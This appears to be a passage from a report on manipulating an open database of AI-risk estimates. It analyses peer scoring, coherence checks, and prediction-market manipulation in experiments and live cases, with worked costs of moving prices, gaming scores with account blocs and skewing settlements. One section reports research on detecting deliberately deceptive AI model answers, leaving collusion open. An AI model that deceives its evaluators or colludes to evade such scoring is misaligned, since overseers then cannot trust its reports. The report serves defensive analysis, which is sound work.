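Suppose the model estimates one contributor's accuracy at 80 percent and two others' at 60 percent each. If the first says "yes" and the others say "no", the odds of "yes" are (0.8/0.2) ÷ (0.6/0.4)² = 1.8 to 1, or 64 percent, so the more accurate contributor outweighs the other two combined. This calculation starts from even odds, so for a rare risk the operators would also have to include the base rate.

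In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the latent-truth model got one set of state capitals entirely right but scored 0.841 on general knowledge, much worse than always answering 50 percent. If the majority is wrong in a consistent way, the model gives more weight to the people who share the error and assigns a very high probability to the wrong answer. Averaging the forecasts of the top tenth of contributors is safer, because the result can still reflect disagreement within that group.

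### Logical coherence

Operators can also check whether each contributor's answers are consistent with one another. If someone gives a 40 percent chance that a company will release a certain AI system, and a 5 percent chance of a major attack if it does, the chance of both must be 2 percent. Operators can tell that an answer of 10 percent is a mistake without waiting for the outcome. Coherence weighting gives less weight to contributors whose answers conflict more.

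Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten consistency rules on AI models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They scored each violation by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Answering 50 percent for an event and 60 percent for its opposite scores 0.01, while answering 89 and 1 percent scores about 0.06. Both sums are ten points off 100, but the measure penalizes errors near 0 and 100 percent more, which is useful for rare risks.

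For some rules, including the one about conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and Brier scores was above 0.9. Consistency on other rules did little to predict accuracy. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters that did worse than always answering 50 percent. They also built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove conflicts. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program targeted, but no more accurate.

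Coherence therefore seems to be an easily faked sign of skill. A manipulator can pass every check with a calculator, and a contributor can hold consistent but false beliefs. The checks are best for finding careless answers. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so researchers will then be able to test whether coherence predicts accuracy over several years.

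### Peer scores for AI models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer scoring to written answers from AI models. A small AI model estimates the probability of one participant's answer, then estimates it again given a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If the probability doubles, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69.

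On about 37,000 questions in 85 subjects, larger models got higher scores. The method also separated honest answers from deliberately deceptive ones when the scoring model was less than a hundredth of the participants' size. Asking a model to judge the answers directly worked worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. However, the questions were mostly exam questions, not forecasts. The proof covers a participant who deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. The proof also needs a large and varied group if participants start from different beliefs.

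*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) estimated AI models' accuracy from patterns of agreement and weighted their votes accordingly. With four fairly strong but now dated models, the weighting raised accuracy from 72.2 to 73.7 percent on one set of questions and from 89.3 to 90.4 percent on another. The best single model scored 91.0 percent on the second set, though nobody could have identified it without the answers.

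In one paper's simulations with two options, choosing the surprisingly popular answer scored 79.9 percent, compared with 85.1 percent for a majority vote. The simulations calculated the expected votes from the models' other answers instead of asking the models to predict them. The method is designed to correct a popular misconception, and it makes results worse when the majority is usually right.

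Shared errors remained the main weakness. Ai and colleagues identified the questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. Their weights raised accuracy on these questions from 17.2 to 24.8 percent, so the combined answer was still wrong on about three-quarters of them.

### Too few answers and too much overlap

AI risk data fit both of Wang and colleagues' assumptions poorly. If each contributor picks 15 entries at random from a list of 1,700, only about one pair in eight will share an entry. Correlated agreement cannot work with so little overlap, so the operators would have to ask everyone the same core questions, perhaps 30 or more.

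Rare events make this harder. Suppose 1 percent of the listed events will happen, and the stand-in has the same error rates as before, 10 and 30 percent. The surrogate method depends on two people both saying "yes" more often than chance would predict, and here the difference is only 0.36 percentage points. With 100 questions and one pair of people drawn for each, random variation in that frequency is about 1.2 points. The operators would need more than 1,100 questions just to make the random variation as small as the difference.

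Many entries also describe nearly the same harm or depend on the same advances in AI, so a long list may contain few independent questions. Wang and colleagues warn against using their method when forecasters discuss the questions first or are programs trained on similar data, both of which are likely in an open database.

### Blocs and lone dissenters

A coordinated bloc can raise its own peer scores without knowing anything. Suppose 100 accounts answer many yes-or-no questions, half of which turn out "yes". Eighty belong to independent contributors who are right 70 percent of the time. The other 20 give identical answers that have nothing to do with the truth. Their correlated agreement scores are:

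| Account | Against each honest account | Against each bloc account | Average over the other 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.08 | 0 | 0.064 |
| Bloc | 0 | 0.50 | 0.096 |

The top ten accounts would all belong to the bloc, which could then set every published estimate. With equal weighting, the bloc's 20 accounts could move the mean by at most 20 percentage points. The bloc overtakes the honest contributors once it has 15 accounts.

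Honest people can produce a similar result if they share an assumption. Suppose members of a large community rely on one published view that is right on 60 percent of questions, and each repeats it 90 percent of the time. One outsider is always right. If everyone answers 0 or 100 percent, the average scores on the usual Brier scale from 0 to 1 are:

| | True Brier score | Surrogate score |
|---|---|---|
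| Community member | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Outsider | 0 | 0.40 |

The members agree so closely that the surrogate method in effect treats their shared view as the truth, so it gives the worst score to the outsider, who is the best forecaster. An employee who has seen an alarming unpublished test result could be in the same position.

One defence is to score each contributor only against unrelated contributors. In the first example, bloc accounts would then score zero and honest accounts 0.08. The operators would need to know who is related, for example through a shared employer, a shared AI model or signs that one person controls several accounts. Similar answers alone don't show that contributors are related, because two people who are always right also agree perfectly. Calibration questions can help, since repeated agreement on the same wrong answers suggests a common source. The defence would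 help the outsider only if the database had enough contributors from outside the community.

Liu and Chen assign each question to three people at random. In an open database, random assignment would stop a bloc from gathering on obscure entries where it faces few honest peers. Their method also gives a score of zero when everyone always submits the same answer, because the estimated error rates then add up to 1. A bloc can avoid the zero score by varying its answers from question to question.

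As with calibration questions, a manipulator could earn a good score honestly and then lie about one risk. Liu and Chen assume that people use the same strategy on every question. They prove that without this assumption, no peer score can make honesty the best choice whatever others do.

Operators can limit the damage by using peer scores only to remove the worst contributors. If they dropped the bottom ten accounts in the bloc example and weighted the rest equally, the bloc's share would rise from 20 to 22 percent, compared with 100 percent under the top-tenth rule.

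## Experiments on manipulating prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders set their own weight by deciding how much money to risk, so the operators don't have to measure them first, as they do with test questions and peer scores. Traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 15 cents can be read as a 15 percent probability.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites the result that if traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a common model of caution, the market price equals the mean of their beliefs weighted by their budgets. For example, if one trader with $900 believes a harm is 10 percent likely and another with $100 believes it is 60 percent likely, the price is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 percent. If the harm does not happen, the first trader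 ends up with about $953 and the second with $47, so the second trader's weight in the next market falls from 10 to 4.7 percent.

Accurate traders gain weight in a prediction market without anyone scoring them, and people without a track record can take part by putting up money. Spreading the same money over ten accounts does not increase its weight. But traders can also use money they didn't earn by forecasting well. A company that wants a low estimate of its product's risks can bring in as much money as it likes, so the market's accuracy depends on how much it costs to distort the price and how quickly other traders correct it.

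### What it costs to move a price

On many sites, traders deal with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. Manifold, a site where users create their own markets, uses a version of the constant product rule, which Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, set out. The program holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, and the price of a "yes" share is:

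price = n / (n + y)

With 100 shares of each kind, the price is 50 percent. A manipulator who wants to raise it to 55 percent makes this trade:

1. The manipulator pays about 10.6 units. The program turns each unit into one "yes" and one "no" share, so it now holds 110.6 of each.
2. The program hands over enough "yes" shares to bring the product of its two reserves back to 100 × 100 = 10,000. That takes about 20.1 shares and leaves it with 90.5.
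3. The new price is 110.6 / (110.6 + 90.5), or 55 percent.

If the true chance is 50 percent, the 20.1 shares bought for 10.6 units are worth about 10.05 units on average, so the manipulator's expected loss is only about half a unit. The manipulator is equally likely to lose all 10.6 units or make a profit of 9.5.

Another trader who knows the true chance can restore the price by paying 9.5 units for 20.1 "no" shares. That trader's expected gain is the same half a unit, so correcting a small distortion earns little. Pushing the price from 50 to 90 percent is much more expensive, requiring 200 units with an expected loss of 67. All these amounts grow in proportion to the program's reserves.

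### Why a manipulator might make prices more accurate

Other traders can expect to win what a manipulator loses, so manipulation may attract people who know the subject. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a trader who wants profit but also wants the price to be close to a target. The other traders know that this person may be present but are uncertain about the target. They allow for the average target in advance, so it has no effect on the price. Informed traders can still profit from the manipulator's unpredictable trades. This encourages more traders to look for evidence, which can make the price more accurate on average.

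*Rah Price Manipulators*, an Overcoming Bias blog post defending the idea, concedes that any single purchase by a manipulator raises the price. Its claim is about the average over everything a manipulator might want and everything traders might know. One reader asked how an insider with genuine evidence could prove they were not a manipulator. Other traders can see only the insider's bets, so they face the same problem as database operators who receive an unexplained estimate of 30 percent.

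The argument needs several conditions:

- Traders must suspect manipulation and have a fair idea of its usual direction.
- They must be able and willing to bet enough against it. An earlier version of the model, in Hanson and Oprea (2004), *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, assumes that traders do not mind risk.
- Extra effort must be able to uncover useful evidence.
- The expected profit must be worth that effort.

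The last condition is the hardest for a risk database to meet, because people won't spend a day studying an obscure risk to earn half a unit unless a unit is worth a lot.

### Laboratory markets

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes an experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) that supported the optimistic view. Shares would pay one of three amounts. The experimenters told half of the traders that one of the wrong amounts could be ruled out, and told the other half the same about the other wrong amount, so the traders could work out the answer together. In some sessions, they paid some traders a bonus based on the median trading price, which gave them a reason to push it up. The other traders allowed for the bias, and the manipulation failed.

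This was a fairly easy test for the market. The direction of the bias was known, and each manipulator bore the full losses from their own bad trades but shared the benefit with the other manipulators, so each had a reason to leave the manipulation to others.

Oprea, Porter and colleagues, in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added observers to an experimental market, who guessed the value of shares from their prices. Manipulators earned more when more observers guessed a target value. They tried to distort prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate as a result.

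Later studies found that manipulation did more damage. Veiga and Vorsatz added a program that bought shares early and sold them late, whether or not this was profitable. *Conceptualization and experimentation of asset market with price manipulation* (2026) gives the mean prices from one of their experiments. When shares were worth 100, the mean price was 132 without a manipulator and 183 with one. When they were worth 220, it was 218 without a manipulator and 217 with one.

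Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to favour the manipulator. Each of eight traders had 300 units and a private hint about whether shares would pay 100 or nothing, which was right two times in three. The manipulator had 1,200 units, a third of all the money, and knew the answer. Separate forecasters watched the market and divided an investment between the two outcomes. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much the forecasters put on the wrong outcome, so trading losses did not reduce it.

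The correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the hints was 0.69 in one session without manipulators and 0.59 in another, where traders had more cash. It was 0.02 in the session with manipulators. In that session, forecasters with no experience did worse than chance, tending to invest more in the wrong outcome. The manipulators made trading profits in almost 70 percent of the rounds in which they were active, while the ordinary traders lost 9 percent of their money on average. Hanson and Oprea argue the opposite, that informed traders profit at the manipulator's expense.

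The experiment had only one 20-round session per condition, so a few people's habits could have affected the results. It does show that the earlier findings do not extend to every manipulator. It also suggests two warning signs, since rounds with a manipulator averaged about 26 trades, compared with 16 in other rounds, and their prices stayed closer to 50. Offers that nobody had yet accepted remained informative, because the manipulators took part in 57 percent of the trades but made only 22 percent of the offers. The forecasters who earned the most relied on these offers and ignored the prices.

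### When suspicion does the damage

Manipulation can also make people distrust accurate prices. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran 14 sessions of 14 markets each. Every session had eight traders and four managers. One of three possible states was true, and the traders together had enough information to identify it. The managers saw the trading prices and voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 units if the chosen policy matched the true state, lost 400 if it matched one of the other states, and earned 100 if the vote kept the status quo.

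In some markets, two traders would get 1,000 units if the managers chose a policy that those traders knew to be wrong. In half of the sessions, the experimenters announced whether these manipulators were present. In the other half, everyone else knew only that there was a 50 percent chance that manipulators were present.

| Manipulators | Highest price marked the true state | Votes that followed the highest price |
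|---|---|---|
| Absent, and everyone knew | 92.9% | 89.3% |
| Absent, but people suspected them | 95.2% | 75.6% |
| Present, and everyone knew | 75% | 58.9% |
| Present, but not announced | 68% | 58.0% |

In the second row, prices were as reliable as in the first, but the managers followed them less often. Always following the highest price would have earned 374 units on average, while the managers' votes were worth only 237. When manipulators were present, many managers voted against the price, and the managers' votes were worth less than the 100 units they could have earned by ignoring the market. Following the highest price would still have earned more than 100.

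The participants were students, and a 50 percent chance of manipulation is high. Still, readers of an open database will rarely know whether anyone has manipulated a figure, so their position is closer to the second and fourth rows than to the first. A general warning that the estimates may be manipulated could lead readers to reject good ones, so operators would do better to publish evidence for or against manipulation of each estimate.

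### Bets at racetracks and on Manifold

In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelled them. The bets visibly moved the odds compared with those on similar horses that Camerer had not bet on. Some bettors seem to have taken the large bets as a sign of inside knowledge and others did not, but the net effect on betting was close to zero.

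In an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets, Rhode and Strumpf placed 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election. They also found that prices soon returned to their earlier levels. With so few markets, it would be hard to tell a lasting shift of a few points from ordinary price movements.

Rasooly and Rozzi solved this problem by using 817 markets on Manifold, many of them about AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they chose at random whether to bet each market's price up by 5 percentage points, bet it down by 5, or do nothing. Users could not exchange Manifold's currency for cash, but they could donate it to charity at 100 units to the dollar. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units to move, so no bet cost more than $2.

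The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the raised and lowered markets, and Rasooly and Rozzi measured how much of it remained:

| Time after the bets | Gap | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

The last figure has a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 8 points and includes 46 markets that had already settled, where an old bet could no longer matter. Without them, 59 percent of the gap remained. In their preregistered plan, Rasooly and Rozzi had expected a gap of only about 3 points after one week.

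Some markets recovered faster than others. The next table shows how much of the gap disappeared in the first week:

| Feature of the market | Markets with it | Markets without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

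Only the first difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. These features were not randomly assigned, so the active markets may have recovered faster for another reason, such as more news about the question. But the pattern fits a model that Rasooly and Rozzi had built.

In the model's basic version, 11 traders have equal wealth and beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and an outsider pushes the price from 50 to 55. Even though these traders ignore the price when forming their beliefs, only about 40 percent of the push disappears. They are cautious and have limited money, so they stop betting before the price has fully returned. If they take the price as evidence, the push lasts longer, and if they adopt the price as their own belief, the push never fades. A forecast on another site could therefore make a market harder to manipulate by giving traders something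 else to rely on. A risk database could provide such a forecast by showing a separate panel's estimate beside the market price.

Manifold later opened markets in a currency that users could redeem for dollars at about one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi used 110 of them to test whether real money removed the effect. This time they moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. On each of the six days with complete data, prices were still higher in the raised markets than in the lowered ones. The gap seemed to shrink faster than in the main experiment, but the difference was small among markets with recent trading, where 43 percent of the gap disappeared, compared with 51 percent in the main experiment. The sample was too small to measure the speed precisely, but play money does not seem to explain why the distortions lasted.

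### Why the two field experiments disagree

Camerer withdrew the bets after about 12 minutes, while Rasooly and Rozzi left theirs in place. Racetrack odds depend on how much money is bet on each horse, so cancelling a bet removes its direct effect on the odds without anyone else having to bet. The racetrack experiment therefore tested whether other bettors would copy a large bet, while the Manifold experiment tested whether they would place bets of their own to reverse one.

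Racetrack bets also settle faster, with winnings paid within minutes. In the main Manifold experiment, every market had at least 30 days left when the bet was made, and some had well over a year. Rasooly and Rozzi add that racetrack bettors probably agree more on what the odds should be because races happen so often. In their model, such agreement makes a price harder to move. They also suggest that a 5-point shift lasted because the new price still looked plausible.

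An AI risk database would be more like Manifold in that a manipulator would leave the bets in place, the questions would take months or years to settle, and honest traders would disagree widely.

### Decision markets

Policymakers may want to know how large a risk is and how much a safeguard would reduce it. In a decision market, traders bet on what will happen under each option, and the decision-maker uses the prices to choose an option. Nobody can observe what would have happened under the rejected options, so bets on those are refunded.

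*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) shows how conditional decision markets can reward traders for distorting prices. In its example, a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time, and bets on the developer who is not hired are void. The market prices are 60 percent for developer A and 80 percent for developer B. One trader believes the right figures are 70 and 80, and so expects no profit if the manager hires B. But the trader can buy shares in A until the price reaches 70, and push the price for B below 70. The manager then hires A, and the trader expects a profit on the A shares and loses nothing on the false bets on B.

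A trader who cares about the decision has an even stronger motive than this one, who does not care who gets the job. For example, regulators might require a safeguard only if the market predicts fewer serious incidents with it than without it. A company that opposes the safeguard could buy "incident" shares in the market that assumes the safeguard is in place. If the price rises far enough, the regulators drop the safeguard and the company gets its money back, so it risks a loss only if the attempt fails.

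In theory, the decision-maker can restore bettors' incentive to be honest by sometimes choosing an option at random, so that a bet on any option might count. But the decision-maker must then sometimes knowingly choose the worse option, which regulators could hardly defend when lives are at stake.

Teschner and colleagues tested these ideas with people recruited online, who knew how many black balls were in each of two urns and whose trades set a price for each urn. The decision-maker wanted to draw a black ball. In the first experiment, each of 398 people traded alone with a market maker. When misleading the decision-maker was profitable, the combined error in the two prices was about 6 points larger than the 33 points seen with no decision to influence. Over all rounds, the worse urn had the higher price 21.8 percent of the time when the decision followed the prices, compared with 17.4 percent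 when there was no decision. Making the decision partly random did not reduce the distortion, and it raised the share of wrong choices to 40.2 percent.

In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, and Teschner and colleagues found no sign of manipulation. The evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that manipulation is not a substantial problem in practice. The estimated effect was close to zero, but its standard error was 5 points, so the true effect could have been as large as the 6-point effect in the first experiment. The participants also had no stake in the decision and earned only about $2.50 each, whereas a company facing an expensive safeguard would have much more to gain.

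### Thin trading, distant settlement and unpaid bets

The Manifold markets had 27 traders on average when Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bets. A database with 1,700 entries would struggle to attract that many to each one. The operators could make prices harder to move by increasing the market maker's reserves. But to make a manipulator expect to lose $1,000 on the push from 50 to 55 percent, they would need reserves of about 200,000 shares of each kind, which would cost them $200,000 for a single entry, and many companies would still gladly pay the $1,000 to change a prominent risk estimate.

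Slow settlement weakens the market further. Maresca gives the example of a share that costs 50 cents when the true chance is 60 percent. The expected profit is 10 cents, or 20 percent, whether the market settles tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, a bond that pays 4 percent a year earns more than that with much less risk, so a sensible trader may not trade to correct the price.

For unlikely events, correcting an exaggerated risk ties up much more money than exaggerating it does. If a market maker's reserves again multiply to 10,000 and the true risk is 5 percent, a manipulator can raise the price from 5 to 10 percent for about 10 units. To bring it back, a trader must buy expensive "no" shares, tying up about 136 units for an expected gain of 3, or 2.3 percent. That return is attractive if the market settles next week, but over five years it is less than half a percent a year.

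Real markets show this kind of bias even without a manipulator. Maresca cites Page and Clemen's study of more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets. Prices were fairly well calibrated close to settlement, but prices for distant events were too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. This bias would be a serious fault in a list of mostly unlikely harms.

Kalshi and Polymarket, two large prediction market companies, now pay interest on open bets. Maresca tested this policy in simulated markets with AI models as traders. When the time to settlement rose from four days to two years, the share of wealth that traders put into the market fell from 75 to 17 percent. With interest, the share rose back to 62 percent, and about 83 percent of the accuracy lost to the longer wait was recovered. Interest is a promising remedy, but real traders may behave differently. The simulated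 delay biased prices by only 0.72 points, while Page and Clemen had found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points. Operators would also have to fund the interest.

Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets that would settle after 2025, partly because very distant markets might be easier to manipulate. Their results could therefore understate how easily estimates can be manipulated in a database with questions about 2030 or 2050.

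Paying traders interest cannot make a market on human extinction reliable. A "yes" share would pay only after everyone had died, so it is worthless to a buyer who wants the payout, while a "no" share pays whenever its owner is alive to spend the money. Traders seeking a profit would therefore push the price towards zero even if they all believed that extinction was 10 percent likely. Some might buy "yes" shares to resell them later, but the price would then depend on their guesses about other traders' fears.

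Smaller catastrophes cause a milder version of the same problem. If traders think a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening, and that the exchange would have a 50 percent chance of paying out afterwards, a share that promises $1 if the disaster happens is worth about 5 cents to them. The price would then understate their estimate of the risk by about half.

Settling a market on a later price or on the traders' own opinions avoids the wait for the outcome. But if a market settles on its final price, a manipulator who can move that price can also decide which bets win. Rasooly and Rozzi also excluded these self-referential markets because they may be trivial to manipulate.

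Markets on warning signs, such as the number of AI incidents recorded next quarter, would settle quickly and could pay the winners. But, as with calibration questions, people could change the count by submitting reports, and a market would let them profit from doing so. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) analyses a similar tactic, in which traders bet on an asset's price and then trade the asset just before settlement to make their bets pay off. Even if the market priced next quarter's incidents accurately, the operators would still have to judge how much a rise in incidents adds to the risk of a catastrophe.

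## Recorded manipulation of live markets and open rankings

In the experiments, the researchers knew who was trying to distort the price. In a live market, analysts can see a large trade but usually have to infer why someone made it. They also have more to look for, because a manipulator can aim at three different targets:

- The price, by trading to raise or lower it.
- The settlement, by influencing the people or rules that decide which bets won.
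- The event itself, by making the predicted thing happen or preventing it.

Other traders can correct a false price but not a wrong settlement. Even an honest, careful settlement does not help if someone has changed the event itself.

### Election betting from 1880 to 2004

Between 1880 and 1944, people in New York, including party officials, bet openly on elections. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) estimate that people bet $158 million in 2000 dollars on the 1916 presidential race, more than twice what the campaigns spent. They searched newspapers and found 46 accusations of manipulation. In 19 of these, someone was accused of betting heavily to shift the odds. The other 27 concerned sham bets between friends, or offers that the bettor withdrew once somebody accepted, and these had little or no effect on the odds.

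Rhode and Strumpf also studied TradeSports, an online market where sudden selling twice pushed down George W. Bush's price before the 2004 election. The table shows what happened to prices in presidential races:

| Episode | First movement | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| New York, accusations of pro-Republican betting | Democrat's price fell 2 points | Within a day |
| New York, accusations of pro-Democratic betting | Democrat's price rose about 12 points | Sharp fall on the second day, then back to the earlier range |
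| TradeSports, 13 September 2004 | Bush's price fell 13 points in 14 minutes | About 45 minutes after the selling ended |
| TradeSports, 15 October 2004 | Bush's price fell 44 points in 3 minutes | About 3 minutes after the selling ended |

When the analysis also included New York's races for governor and mayor, the effect of pro-Democratic betting lasted longer. Five days after the accusations, prices were still above their earlier range.

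The evidence of intent is weak for New York. It consists of newspaper accusations, and real news may have moved the odds on the same day. In 2004, TradeSports confirmed that a single investor had caused the October fall. Rhode and Strumpf calculated that this investor would have lost more than 10 percent by buying the shares back immediately, so a quick profit was an unlikely motive. But in September, the same tactic could have earned up to 4 percent.

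A manipulator may be satisfied even if the price recovers. The October trades required about $20,000, and the *Wall Street Journal* covered them. A full-page advertisement in the paper would have cost about $200,000.

### One large trader on Intrade

In 2012, a trader on the Irish site Intrade seems to have held a price steady rather than moving it suddenly. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, examined almost 300,000 trades in the site's market on that year's US presidential election. One account, which they call Trader B, consistently bet on Mitt Romney and against Barack Obama, and lost nearly $6.9 million.

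On the afternoon of election day, the market had standing offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney shares at 28 to 30 percent and to sell more than 35,000 Obama shares at 70 to 71 percent. To push Obama's price higher, traders first had to buy all the Obama shares on offer. In the early evening this would have cost more than $100,000, and traders could not transfer new money to the site quickly enough.

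Trader B spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes to hold the prices there. At about 9 pm, as the last swing state closed its polls, Trader B withdrew, and Obama's price jumped to its level on Betfair, a British betting exchange.

The barrier lasted several hours, but a smaller gap had existed for months, with Obama's price 5 to 10 points higher on Betfair than on Intrade. Trader B was probably not the only cause, since moving money between the two sites was expensive and 87 percent of Intrade's traders never switched sides.

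Rothschild and Sethi considered several motives:

- **Belief in Romney.** Romney shares were cheaper on Betfair, so a believer should have bought them there. But Betfair was harder to use, especially for Americans.
- **Insurance against losses on shares.** In 2004, share prices had risen and fallen with the Republican candidate's chances. In 2012, they fell slightly after a debate that helped Romney, so a bet on Romney would have been poor insurance.
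- **Profit from moving the stock market.** This would have failed for the same reason.
- **Politics.** A higher price for Romney could have kept donors, volunteers and voters from giving up.

They find the political motive more plausible but cannot rule out that the trader believed Romney would win. The trader's large standing offers are the best evidence for manipulation. Leaving them open while news arrives is an expensive way to bet, because people who hear the news first can accept them.

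Observers noticed the offers during the afternoon and posted pictures of them online. They could also see that Betfair's price was different. An entry in a risk database might have no second estimate for comparison.

### Large bets on Polymarket

A large trader can look like a manipulator without being one. Before the 2024 US presidential election, four Polymarket accounts bet heavily on Donald Trump. Bloomberg's *Election-Betting Site Polymarket Says Trump Whale Identified as French Trader* (2024) reported that all four belonged to one French trader, who had spent more than $45 million.

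Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, so researchers could trace them. In *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, Tsang and Yang (2026) estimated how far a net purchase of $1 million would move a price of 50 percent. The estimate was about 13 points when the market was thin, but only a quarter of a point by October. At the October rate, $30 million of purchases would add about 7 points if nobody traded against them. Other traders did trade against them, and large sums also went into bets on Kamala Harris.

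In a later version, *The Anatomy of a Blockchain Prediction Market* (2026), Tsang and Yang say this pattern fits disagreement better than one-sided manipulation. But people would also have bet against a manipulator, so money on both sides is weak evidence of the French trader's motive.

The way the trader placed the bets is better evidence. Business Insider found that two of the accounts had made as many as 2,500 bets in 24 hours, some for only a dollar. Splitting up an order this way helps keep the price from rising, which suits someone who wants to buy at a low price, whereas a manipulator would usually want the price to rise. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *The French 'whale' who made massive pro-Trump bets* that the trader also claimed to be interested only in the money. Polymarket said it had found no evidence of attempted manipulation, though it had an interest in reaching that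 conclusion.

A limit on each person's bets would have reduced the trader's influence. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares exchanges without such limits to PredictIt, where the limit was $850. Over the final month, Trump's chance averaged 57 to 60 percent on the unlimited exchanges, 53 percent on PredictIt and 50 to 51 percent in models based on polls. The unlimited exchanges had the best Brier scores. The paper attributes this to PredictIt's limit, which also restricts traders who are good at correcting prices.

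This is weak evidence against limits. PredictIt's score of 0.219 is about what a 53 percent forecast of the winner would get, so the comparison seems to rest on a single result. If Trump had lost, the ranking would have been reversed. Putting $30 million into the market under an $850 limit would have taken about 35,000 accounts, so a limit can be a strong protection if each person can have only one account.

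### When a moved price becomes news

News organisations now quote market prices regularly, which gives people another reason to move them. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) found 44,976 price movements of at least 5 points in 2024 and 2025 that came with a burst of one-sided trading. In the days after such a movement, journalists quoted the market's odds about a third more often than in its ordinary weeks.

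The researchers do not treat these movements as manipulation, because the same news could have moved the price and led to the article. They also estimated how much money usually accompanies a 5-point movement:

| Markets by earlier trading volume | Typical money behind a 5-point movement | Share of movements quoted within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% |
| Highest fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% |

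Dividing the cost of moving a market's price by the share of markets that journalists quote gives roughly $0.9 million for the lowest fifth and $0.8 million for the highest. Obscure markets are cheap to move, but journalists seldom quote them. Getting a false price into the news could cost much less than these figures, because traders can later sell the shares they bought. A manipulator could also send the new price to journalists instead of waiting for them to notice it.

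For technology markets, the typical amount was $8,144. A company could easily afford that, so the operators of a risk database should check sudden changes most carefully in the entries that journalists and policymakers already use.

### Disputed settlements

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the market settled as "yes" although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. About $7 million had been traded. Unlike a distorted price, this error was final, so "yes" shares paid in full and "no" shares became worthless.

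Polymarket uses a system called UMA to settle such questions. Anyone can propose a result by putting up a deposit, and the result stands if nobody challenges it. If someone does, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) warns that a few large holders can influence the result.

A voter who also bets can profit from a wrong decision. Once an outcome is nearly certain, shares in the losing side may cost only 2 cents. If the voters then wrongly pick that side, $10,000 worth of those shares pays $500,000.

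The wrong result in the Ukraine market does not prove that anyone intended it. Sometimes the question causes the dispute, as when the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship had two winners but the market could accept only one. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they examined arose because someone had proposed a result too early, which may be an honest mistake.

They propose letting anyone appeal a vote to a trusted reviewer, who could take the deposits of people who voted for a wrong result. The vote would go ahead only if controlling it required deposits at least as large as the possible gain. In simulations based on past Polymarket markets, 99 percent of the markets that met this condition needed at most about $120 in voter rewards under the main cost assumptions. The proposal still relies on a reviewer everyone trusts, much as the AI Incident Database relies on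 its editors.

Settlement matters in a risk database even if nobody bets, because it determines contributors' track records. If a manipulator gets a calibration question settled wrongly, every account that gave the wrong answer gains weight. Operators can reduce this risk by naming each question's settlement source before they collect estimates, and by letting contributors appeal.

### Changing the event

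In February 2026, Polymarket introduced a bet on whether the price of bitcoin would be higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* presents evidence that some traders bought these bets and then traded bitcoin itself in the last few seconds of the period. The study calls this settlement manipulation, although the bets were settled correctly, using a bitcoin price that the traders had changed.

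The researchers compared trading on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the new bet appeared. Net buying or selling in the final ten seconds rose by about 50 percent. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the two sides had nearly equal chances, since a small price change could then decide the result. In these close cases, about a quarter of the price movement disappeared within ten seconds, whereas the effect of real news would have lasted.

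They then selected the 10 percent of periods with the most unusual trading at the end, about 1,600 periods. When the late trading went against a side that had a 90 to 100 percent chance of winning, that side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in normal periods.

Hedging does not explain the pattern well. Companies that sell these bets sometimes trade bitcoin to protect themselves against losses, but they would normally do so gradually, and they have little left to protect against once the result is almost certain.

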